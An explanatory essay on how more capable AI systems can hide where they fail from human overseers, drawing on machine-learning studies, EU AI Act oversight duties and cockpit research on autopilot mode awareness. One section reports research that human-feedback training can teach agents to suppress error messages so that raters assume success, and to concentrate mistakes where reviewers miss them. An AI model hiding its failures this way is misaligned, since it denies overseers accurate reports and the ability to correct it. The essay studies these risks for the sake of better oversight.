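# When greater AI competence hides its failure boundaries from human overseers

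## What an overseer needs to know about where a system fails

A human overseer of an automated system watches or reviews its work and can stop, correct or reject it. Pilots do this with autopilots, radiologists with software that reads scans, and programmers with AI models that write code. An overseer can rarely redo everything the system does, so they have to guess where it is likely to be wrong and check there. Researchers in aviation, psychology and machine learning have asked whether this guessing gets harder as systems get better, and whether the harm from worse guesses can outweigh the benefit of fewer errors.

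Early large language models failed at sums like 20 + 183, but nobody used them as calculators, so those failures hardly mattered. Models a few generations later could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people some reason to trust them with sums, yet a model would still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. The same model might answer correctly if the user typed "3913 + 92 =" or just asked again. According to *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), users knew that the early models had no operating range for addition, but misjudged where the later models' range ended.

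Newer models still had a version of the problem. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all since superseded), 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, but not steadily. GPT-5 did noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits before the model processes them. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run short programs removed nearly all the errors. The few that remained occurred when the model skipped the program or miscopied its result.

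By November 2026, the weak spots had moved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary questions and traced about 73% of the wrong answers to misread images, such as miscounted objects. The exam includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so its results show where models still fail on easy questions but give little indication of how often ordinary users encounter these failures.

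### Delegating, reviewing and intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts: monitoring a system and intervening when needed. Deciding what to delegate to the system comes before both and belongs with them. One of the paper's examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. Someone first has to decide which scans the tool should read. A radiologist then reviews the regions it highlights and overrules it where it seems wrong, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. All of them need to know something about where the tool fails, but the person who delegates needs to know this for whole classes of scans, and the radiologist for the scan on the screen.

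An error that the overseer accepts as correct goes undetected, and in the radiology case it reaches the patient. Gaube and colleagues say that catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, whether the particular overseer can detect it, and whether the available intervention works. They also warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so.

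### The failure boundary

A system's failure boundary separates the cases it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call this the error boundary and define it as a function that takes each input and the system's output for it, and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it is not. The overseer has a mental model, a rougher function that uses the features the person can see to guess whether to trust the system. Where the two functions differ, the overseer either accepts a wrong output or rejects a correct one.

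Their example is a doctor who uses a program to decide which patients need costly outpatient care to keep them from returning to hospital. Suppose the program is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and nobody else. The doctor can learn that rule and ignore the program for those patients. The rule gets harder to learn if the program is also wrong about older patients with high blood pressure, and harder still if it is right about one in ten patients within a failing group, for reasons the doctor cannot see.

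To study how people learn rules that describe a machine's failures, Bansal and colleagues ran a game in which paid online workers accepted or rejected a machine's verdicts on objects moving along a production line. The workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning where the machine failed. They earned more when one rule described the failures than when two were needed. One worker, whose machine erred on small circles, first thought it erred on small red circles and took about 45 rounds to find the correct rule.

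The rules for where a system fails are messier outside a game. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports on people who used an AI assistant to look for stalled blood vessels in videos. After the last stage of the study, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked if they knew what types of error the assistant made. Most believed that it erred equally often on stalled and flowing vessels, whichever of three versions they had used, although two of the versions each made one kind of error more often than the other.

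For language models, the boundary is often a zone rather than a line, and within it a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same kind of task. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) defines a model's capability frontier as the difficulty levels where its accuracy is between 30% and 90%. These levels differ from model to model. In that study, Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed above 90% at every difficulty level, while Llama3-8B's fell below 30% on the harder problems. An overseer who has learned one model's limits may therefore have to learn the next model's from scratch.

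### Four kinds of cue

Overseers seldom see a boundary directly. They rely on cues, meaning anything they can perceive that makes an error more or less likely.

An overseer can use features of the task as cues before the system has done anything. Difficulty is the obvious cue. Novelty is another, so a tool that has read thousands of adult scans deserves more suspicion when it reads a child's. Difficulty helps only to the extent that the system's errors fall on the tasks that people find hard, a property called difficulty concordance. Yet across the question types that Kelly and colleagues tested, models tended to be wrong more often on the types that people found easier (a rank correlation of −0.64). GPT-5's preference for digit counts divisible by three was also a real regularity, but no user would have thought to look for it.

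Clumsy wording or an inconsistency in the output can show that something is wrong. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, and in 42 of them the response reached the correct result and then gave a different final answer. A reader who looks at the working will catch that. The smallest and fastest models produced 111 of the 132. By contrast, *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how leading systems of early 2026 failed on questions from mathematicians' own research. They produced long, well-typeset, formally structured proofs that were wrong in substance and contained no admission of ignorance. Models have since become much better at mathematics, but the example shows that the look of an answer may reveal little about whether it is correct.

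An overseer can also take cues from how a system behaves while it works. A car that wanders in its lane under automatic steering gives its driver a reason to take the wheel. With language models, the equivalents are hesitation, abstention (declining to answer or act instead of risking an error) and self-flagging (marking an output as doubtful, or stopping to ask). Such behaviour is a cue only if it occurs more often when the system is wrong. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, against 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not label the correct answers for hedging, so it is unclear from these figures whether Anthropic's models hedge more when they are wrong or simply hedge more overall.

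A system's track record is the cue that most directly reflects how often it errs, but the record contains fewer examples of failure as errors get rarer. An overseer who checks 50 cases a day will see an error about every other day if the system fails once in 100 cases, but only about once every 20 working days if it fails once in 1,000, which leaves very little from which to learn a pattern. It is sensible to check a system somewhat less as it improves, but a good record also encourages complacency, which means checking less often than the actual error rate and the stakes warrant.

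### Capability, reliability and the quality of warnings

Capability is how often a system succeeds on a set of tasks, and reliability is how consistently and predictably it behaves, whatever its average success rate. Kelly and colleagues measured both by asking four close variants of each question, several times each. On single tries, GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 91.2%. The chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each was 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 63.0% for Claude Opus 5.5, with refusals to answer accounting for about four points of the Claude model's shortfall. Systems with similar capability scores can therefore differ a lot in how safely a person can leave them unsupervised.

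*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) breaks reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on how much damage a failure does. Its consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, as early language models did at arithmetic. Those models were useless for arithmetic but caused no trouble. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

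Observability is how well a system's feedback shows an overseer what the system is doing and what it will do next. A coding agent that displays each command before running it is more observable than one that reports only at the end. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends that designers make errors visible to the operator before the consequences become unacceptable. A report that the agent has already deleted a database comes too late. Pilots need a special form of this knowledge called mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the autopilot is in and how it will behave in that mode.

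Many systems can also attach a confidence score to their outputs, and these scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success, so that of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks successes above failures. A system that reads scans, reports 90% confidence on every one and is right on 90% of them has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Its scores would not help a radiologist with time to recheck ten scans choose which ten. A system that reports 60% on every scan it gets right and 50% on every scan it gets wrong is poorly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, so the radiologist could find every error by rechecking the scans scored 50%.

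### Three claims to test

The worry that better systems hide their failures from the people in charge of them combines three claims, any of which could be false while the others hold:

1. Overseers depend on cues to catch errors.
2. Gains in capability weaken those cues.
3. The fall in the number of errors does not make up for the loss.

It seems safest to say that overseers need cues to tell when an AI is failing, except where they can easily check the whole answer, for example by putting a sum through a calculator. In other cases, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) argues, people use their mental model of when an AI fails to decide when to rely on it, and a wrong model leaves blind spots. In the experiment behind *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted failures in AIs that played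 a combat game. One rule made the AI stop attacking if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood such a rule could switch the AI off at the right moment, or lure the enemy out of the corner and keep using it.

It is much less certain that the cues to errors will weaken. Progress might remove conspicuous errors first, because users report those and developers fix them, and leave the plausible ones. It might equally remove errors on easy tasks and leave them only on the hardest, where people already expect them. Better systems could also indicate more reliably when their answers are uncertain.

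A more accurate machine can leave its user worse off if its errors are harder to foresee. In a game that Bansal and colleagues ran, a worker gained 4 cents for accepting a machine's correct verdict, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting a verdict. If a machine is right 90% of the time and the worker knows exactly when it fails, then over 100 rounds the worker accepts the 90 correct verdicts, rejects the rest and earns 360 cents. If a second machine is right 95% of the time but the worker cannot foresee its errors, accepting everything earns 95 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 300 cents. The second machine would have to be right 98% of the time to match the first. With a loss of 4 cents per error instead of 16, the worker would earn the same with either machine. The net effect therefore depends on how much harm an undetected error does and on how much of the failure boundary people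 could see to begin with, which in practice is never all of it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may sometimes make the better teammate. Rabanser and colleagues go further and prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That seems too strong as a general rule, since unpredictable failures can be rare enough that the system is still the better choice.

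### The duty of oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, override it and halt the system. The wording presupposes that a person can come to understand a system's limits. If capability gains do weaken the cues, suppliers will find the duty harder to meet with each better system, unless they build replacements into the interface.

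The duty does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, starts it on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. Suppliers therefore still have no official benchmark for how well an overseer must understand a system's limits.

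## Theory: how a more accurate system can leave more undetected errors

The number of errors that get past an overseer depends on how much work the system does, how often it errs, and what share of its errors the overseer catches:

undetected errors = number of tasks × error rate × (1 − share caught)

| Accuracy | Tasks | Errors | Share caught | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
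| 95% | 100 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 10 | 0% | 10 |

In these invented cases, the 95% system makes half as many errors as the 90% system but leaves slightly more errors undetected. The 99% system leaves fewer errors undetected than either of the others, even with nobody checking it, unless people respond to its accuracy by giving it ten times as much work.

With the number of tasks fixed, a gain in accuracy makes things worse if the share of errors missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Write *e*₁ and *e*₂ for the old and new error rates, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the shares missed. The condition is then

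*m*₂ / *m*₁ > *e*₁ / *e*₂

Between the first two rows of the table, the error rate halves, but the share of errors missed rises from 20% to 50%, so more errors go undetected. This effect has a limit, because the share missed can't exceed 100%, which is five times the original 20%. Any system with less than a fifth of the original error rate, which here means one more than 98% accurate, therefore leaves fewer undetected errors than the system in the first row, however badly oversight decays.

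The limit is even tighter when overseers were already missing many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgements of teaching videos and missed 56% of the errors that researchers had planted in them. If a later version made half as many errors, fewer would get through even if the experts stopped reviewing altogether. Fading cues can do the most harm where overseers now catch nearly every error. Those cases are hard to identify because, according to *The Checking Problem* (2026), every pilot of an AI tool reports accuracy but almost none report how detectable the errors are.

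After a large gain in accuracy, then, undetected errors do more total harm only if people delegate more work or each error becomes more harmful. A system that is right 99.9% of the time and goes unchecked leaves 0.1 undetected errors per 100 tasks, against 2 for the checked 90% system. It would have to do more than 20 times as much work, or make errors more than 20 times as harmful, before the total harm exceeded the old level. Smaller changes are enough when the gain is modest. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications, because AI has made them easier to produce, while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Extra volume also brings extra benefits, such as the 990 tasks done correctly in the last row of the table.

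### Why overseers might catch a smaller share

One possibility is that the cues stop distinguishing wrong outputs from right ones. A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears with wrong outputs than with right ones. The *EduPanel* experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct judgements, so their disagreement had a likelihood ratio of 4.4. Suppose awkward wording appears in 45% of an AI model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, a ratio of 9. If further training polishes the prose until 5% of both are awkward, the ratio falls to 1 and awkward wording no longer helps identify errors. An overseer who still checks only the awkward answers then catches 5% of the errors instead of 45%.

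A cue can also become less useful because errors are rarer, even if it keeps all its information. The odds that an answer with awkward wording is wrong equal the overall odds of an error multiplied by the cue's likelihood ratio. If 10% of answers are wrong, the overall odds are 1 to 9, and a ratio of 9 raises them to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. If 1% are wrong, the overall odds are 1 to 99, and the same ratio raises them to only 1 to 11, or about an 8% chance.

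The overseer in this second case can still catch errors. Out of 1,000 answers, the less accurate model gives 90 awkward ones, of which 45 are wrong, while the more accurate model gives about 54, of which 4 or 5 are wrong. Someone who reads every awkward answer catches 45% of the errors with either model, and has less to read with the more accurate one. But the work is less rewarding, with about 12 answers to read for each error found instead of 2. The share caught falls only if the overseer gives up or stops paying attention, and *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets.

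It is also hard to learn where a system fails when it rarely does. According to the rule of three, a rule of thumb from medical statistics, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication. After 300 flawless tasks, an error rate of 1% is still plausible, since a system with that error rate would complete 300 tasks without a mistake about one time in 20.

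That is only the overall error rate. If the 300 tasks include 30 of each of ten kinds, the overseer can rule out only error rates above roughly 10% for any one kind. The overseer also needs examples of failures to work out what they have in common, and these get scarcer as the system improves. Unnoticed errors are recorded as successes, so the record is inaccurate as well as sparse.

Longer experience may not fix this. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) point out that feedback is noisy because people use the same model for very different tasks, and that new models arrive within months. They also note that people usually find out whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice. An update can undo what users have learned about where to trust an AI, a problem that *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) addresses. Bansal and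 colleagues summarise earlier work in which a more accurate update could make the human-AI team perform worse if it introduced errors in cases that the old version had got right.

### The shape of the failure boundary

How many failures an overseer must see depends on what the boundary looks like. Bansal and colleagues describe boundaries by their parsimony (how simply they can be stated) and their stochasticity (how inconsistently they hold). In their production-line game, a boundary might be "red and square", or the less parsimonious "red and square, or small and circular". Workers did worse with two rules than with one, and also when the objects had more visible features, since that left more possible rules to consider. Adding conditions to a single rule raised scores, because it confined the machine's errors to a narrower group of objects.

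Stochasticity has two parts, the chance of an error inside the group the rule describes and the chance of an error outside it. In the cleanest version of the game, the machine was wrong about every object inside the group and none outside it. When the researchers lowered the error rate inside the group to 85% or 70% and kept it at 0% outside, learning was harder, but the share of workers who decided correctly still rose with practice. When the machine was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the group and 15% of those outside it, that share stayed close to 50%. Each condition had only 25 workers. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam, which may make the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

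A failure boundary can look random to a person because the machine uses features the person cannot see. A system that draws on more information may therefore be more accurate and yet fail in ways that seem arbitrary to its user. Bansal and colleagues did not test this possibility, because they set the boundaries in their experiments themselves. Their results show that erratic boundaries hurt people's decisions, but not whether more accurate systems have such boundaries.

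A more erratic boundary doesn't always make the worker worse off, either. In the game, a worker gains 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one. Suppose the machine is wrong only about the small circles, which make up 10 of every 100 objects, and is wrong about all of them. As before, a worker who knows this rejects them, earns 360 cents and lets no errors through. An update then leaves just one small circle in ten wrong, with no visible pattern. The worker should now accept everything, which lets one error through but earns 99 × 4 − 16 = 380 cents, 20 more than before the update. If accepting a wrong verdict cost more than 36 cents, though, the worker should keep rejecting every small circle and would gain nothing from the update.

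### Which errors survive training

Developers mostly fix the errors that somebody notices. If training removes those, the errors that remain are the ones people miss. This selection argument needs another step to show that a more accurate system can leave more undetected errors.

Suppose a system makes 10 errors per 100 tasks, and its overseer would notice 8 of them. If training removes 6 of those 8, accuracy rises from 90% to 96%, but the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 50%, and 2 errors per 100 tasks still go undetected. The overseer may well be misled, because they see three quarters fewer errors while the undetected errors, which do the damage, are as frequent as before. Removing noticeable errors cannot by itself increase the number of undetected ones. That number rises only if training makes noticeable errors unnoticeable or produces new errors that people miss.

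*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach an AI to hide its failures. In this method, people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, and training pushes the AI towards what they prefer. If the raters see only part of what happened, training favours whatever looks best in that part. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater reads only a log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message, but the agent can suppress it. The rater then sees nothing about that installation and may assume the agent never attempted it, which looks better than failing. If the rater rarely suspects a hidden failure, the agent learns to suppress the error messages.

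The general theorem concerns behaviour that is optimal according to such feedback but not in reality. Compared with a truly optimal alternative that the feedback underrates, this behaviour must cause raters to overestimate its results more, sacrifice real performance so that they underestimate it less, or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the rater. Under the same model of how people choose, the problem disappears when raters see everything, because their choices then identify the best behaviour. Suspicious raters can also remove the incentive to hide failures, but too much suspicion has a drawback. In another example, a rater who doubts that a silent log means success leads the agent to print long logs that nobody wants to read.

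In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the selection argument to AI agents that do safety research. They expect training for human approval to concentrate the agents' mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, especially on tasks where expert judgement is itself unreliable. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. And because agents produce so much work, reviewers may have to hurry.

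This argument is about a future trend. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch, and that in most fields later work exposes the mistakes reviewers miss. When code crashes or a forecast turns out wrong, developers can train on that outcome instead of on anyone's approval. The selection argument is therefore strongest where flaws surface too late to be useful, or never surface.

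### When checking less is the right choice

Someone who catches a smaller share of errors may be spending their time well, because checking takes effort and finds less as errors get rarer. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how much checking is worthwhile.

In Lijo's model, an AI's draft contains an error with probability *q*. If there is one, the worker needs κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of still having missed it after *V* minutes is *e*^(−*V*/κ). A found error takes *R* minutes to repair. An undetected one costs *c* minutes later, often somebody else's. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance that an undetected error remains is *q* × *e*^(−*V*/κ). One more minute finds it with probability of about 1/κ and saves *c* − *R* minutes, so the worker should keep going until

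*q* × *e*^(−*V*/κ) = κ / (*c* − *R*)

and shouldn't check at all if *q* is below the right-hand side to begin with. The left-hand side is the rate of undetected errors. The right-hand side doesn't contain *q*. So a worker who knows the AI's error rate lets through the same number of errors per 100 drafts however good the AI is, until it is good enough to leave unchecked.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets out, which gives a threshold of 0.85%. If the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, the worker should check each for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of the errors. If it is wrong in 2%, they should check for about 4 minutes and will catch 58%. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, and each draft from the more accurate AI takes about 8 minutes less to check. Tracking only the share of errors caught would make oversight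 look as if it were collapsing. The error rate stays exactly the same because of the model's assumptions. If the worker stops at the first error found, slightly more errors get through with better AIs, with 0.60% of drafts going out wrong when the AI errs in 30% of them and 0.84% when it errs in 2%.

This assumes the worker knows *q*. Someone who believes the AI errs *m* times less often than it does lets through *m* times as many errors as someone who knows *q*, as long as they still check at all. Suppose the 10% system is replaced by one that is wrong 5% of the time, and the worker thinks it is wrong 1% of the time. Undetected errors rise from 0.85 to 4.2 per 100 drafts, even though the AI makes half as many errors. Trusting the AI too much is also much worse than trusting it too little. With the numbers in Lijo's example, overestimating the AI by a factor of ten can lose 33.5 minutes per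 draft, including later damage, while underestimating it by the same factor loses about 7.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it supports the logic of the model more than its application to human overseers. The reviewer also tended to check everything or nothing, switching near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives similar jumps for human workers, in which a small change in the AI's or the worker's ability leads them to stop checking the work they delegate. A minor upgrade could therefore cause an abrupt rise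 in undetected errors.

An overseer has to check many outputs to establish that an AI is accurate enough to leave unchecked, and one who has already cut back on checking is not collecting that evidence. By the rule of three, a worker in Lijo's example would need to fully check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

Someone who chooses how carefully to check an AI's work also needs a reason to catch its errors. Suppose an employer pays for correct final answers and the AI is wrong once in 100 tasks. Careful checking then affects the pay on at most one task in 100, so that one payment has to justify the effort of checking all 100. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that with a fixed payment per correct answer, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion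 to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy also require pay to grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The employer can avoid this by planting errors in a known share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one caught, because the reward then depends on how many errors the employer plants.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that an organisation may reasonably prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, oversight costs less when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

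Even workers who judge correctly how much to check can produce more failures in total, because they put the time they save into more projects. In Qi and Wang's model, a worker sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it, and then reviews and corrects the result. Suppose setup takes an hour. Without AI, the worker's best choice is to spend another 1.15 hours on each project, which yields 0.32 successful projects an hour. With an AI that gets 25% of projects right, a worker who knows this rate cuts the extra time to 0.71 hours and completes 0.37 successful projects an hour. A worker who thinks the same AI gets at least half of them right doesn't review at all and completes 0.25 an hour, fewer than with no AI. Qi and Wang show that when workers overestimate the AI by enough, making it more capable lowers total output over part of the capability range.

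The well-informed worker also produces more failed projects, 0.22 an hour compared with 0.15 when working alone. In the model, a failed project is worth nothing, so the only loss is the time spent on it. If each failure did as much harm as a success did good, the worker would be better off working alone than reviewing so lightly.

Reducing human review is easiest to defend where the overseer can tell which cases are safe to skip. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions on the uncertain cases added almost nothing. Such a policy depends on how well the AI's confidence scores separate its correct answers from its errors, since no one reviews the errors it makes with confidence.

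## Aviation accidents and cockpit studies of mode awareness

Airline pilots have supervised capable automation since the 1980s, and investigators have studied the resulting accidents in great detail. The cockpit is therefore a good place to look for real cases of the problem modelled in the previous section, in which a machine performs so well that its overseers can no longer tell where it might fail.

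### How an airliner flies itself

A flight management system is a group of linked computers that can control an airliner from shortly after take-off until it lands. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the system on the Boeing 737-300. Pilots type a route, with altitudes and speeds along the way, into a keyboard unit with a small screen. On a separate panel, they turn knobs to set single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, and press buttons to choose a mode.

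The mode determines which target the system follows and how. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. In level change mode, it holds a chosen airspeed and climbs or descends at whatever rate results. In vertical navigation mode, it follows the profile that the pilots typed in beforehand. Short labels called mode annunciators show which modes are active. They appear on the same display as the artificial horizon, which shows whether the aircraft is level.

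Modes also change without a command from the pilots when the aircraft reaches a target, such as levelling off at a chosen altitude, or when the system acts to prevent something unsafe. If a pilot in vertical speed mode sets too steep a climb and the airspeed goes out of range, the system automatically switches to level change mode, which can sharply change the rate of climb.

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the mode the machine is in. With a word processor, the user can make this error only by doing something. Sarter and Woods point out that when a machine changes its own modes, people can also go wrong by doing nothing, because they don't notice they need to step in.

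Before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, it had entered open descent mode without the crew noticing. In this mode, the engines go to idle, the system holds the airspeed by lowering the nose, and it ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. Pilots normally started an open descent by selecting a lower altitude and then pulling a knob. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, selecting a lower one started the descent without the knob. The pilot at Bangalore selected a lower altitude within that range, presumably without realising how close the old target was, and so had no reason to look for a change of mode. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

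The automation at Bangalore worked as designed. Overseeing a system in such a case poses a different difficulty from looking for wrong answers. The pilots needed to know the boundary between situations where the system would do what they expected and situations where it would do something else.

### What pilots misunderstood

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots who had had a puzzling experience may have been more likely to reply, so the figure could be too high for the airline as a whole.

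The incidents they described are more informative. In one, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew hadn't updated the cruising altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the displayed point where its descent should have begun, it flew straight on. By the time the pilots worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. The dive set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

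Problems with vertical navigation, like this one, were the most common. Another 28 reports concerned modes that changed by themselves, and 54 arose because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. An entry that one version accepted would fail in another, often when the crew was short of time.

Sarter and Woods then watched 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience on the 737-300, and the other six were finishing their training for it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern. The difficulties appeared when the researchers introduced unusual events.

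Just before take-off, the researchers asked each of the 20 pilots how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again if a pilot merely pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left that step out. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and couldn't say what it was for. Seven pilots did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's signals, which they would have to do immediately if another aircraft got in the way. The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway. The related markings vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice.

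Several pilots could recite how the system worked but didn't apply that knowledge when they needed it. Others had never had reason to discover the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots get by with a few familiar methods and rarely meet situations that would expose their misunderstandings. They may therefore overestimate their knowledge, and surveys that rely on their own judgement would understate the gaps.

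The sample was small, and the researchers chose events that they expected to cause trouble, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary flights. The pilots also described the abandoned take-off instead of carrying it out. However, these limitations do not easily explain the contrast with the routine tasks. Pilots who handle the system well in routine flight may still have a poor idea of what it will do in unusual situations.

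### Whether pilots read the annunciators

Earl Wiener, who studied pilots of early computerised cockpits, found that they often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth question: "how in the world did we get into that mode?" In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), they define an automation surprise as the moment when a crew finds the autopilot doing something unexpected, or failing to do something expected. They argue that these surprises are most likely when the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users misunderstand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

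Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. The annunciators could have warned them earlier, so researchers have used eye tracking to find out whether pilots look at them. Sarter (2024) reviewed this work for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*. In one experiment, by Björklund and colleagues in 2006, 12 professional pilots flew simulated one-hour trips with 418 mode changes in all. After about 40% of the changes, the pilots never looked at the annunciator. It made no significant difference whether a pilot or the automation had caused the change.

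Pilots can look at a mode annunciator without noticing that it shows the wrong mode. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots spent an average of 2.5% of their scanning time on the annunciators. At three points, the researchers made an annunciator display a mode that didn't belong in that phase of flight. Ten to twelve pilots looked at it each time, but only one pilot noticed anything wrong, and only once.

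That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because the false labels didn't alter how the aircraft flew. Pilots who were watching its speed and altitude had an accurate picture of its flight and saw no sign of trouble. In general, pilots in these studies preferred to watch the aircraft's behaviour rather than the mode labels. In 2001, Diez and colleagues interrupted five pilots during simulated flights and found that they recalled altitude and airspeed well but often couldn't name the active mode. Relying on the aircraft's behaviour is sensible while it agrees with the labels, but the warning comes late when they differ, since a wrong mode may not affect the flight path until minutes after it engages.

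Some crews did watch the labels. In a 2015 study of ten airline crews flying approaches, at least one pilot was looking at the annunciators about 12% of the time. The pilot not flying glanced at them about every four seconds. Part of the difference may be that modes matter more during an approach than during an hour's flight between cities.

Gaze is an imperfect measure of awareness. Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look at an indicator without understanding it, and can know what it shows without looking at it. A pilot who has just pressed a button may know the new mode without looking at the indicator.

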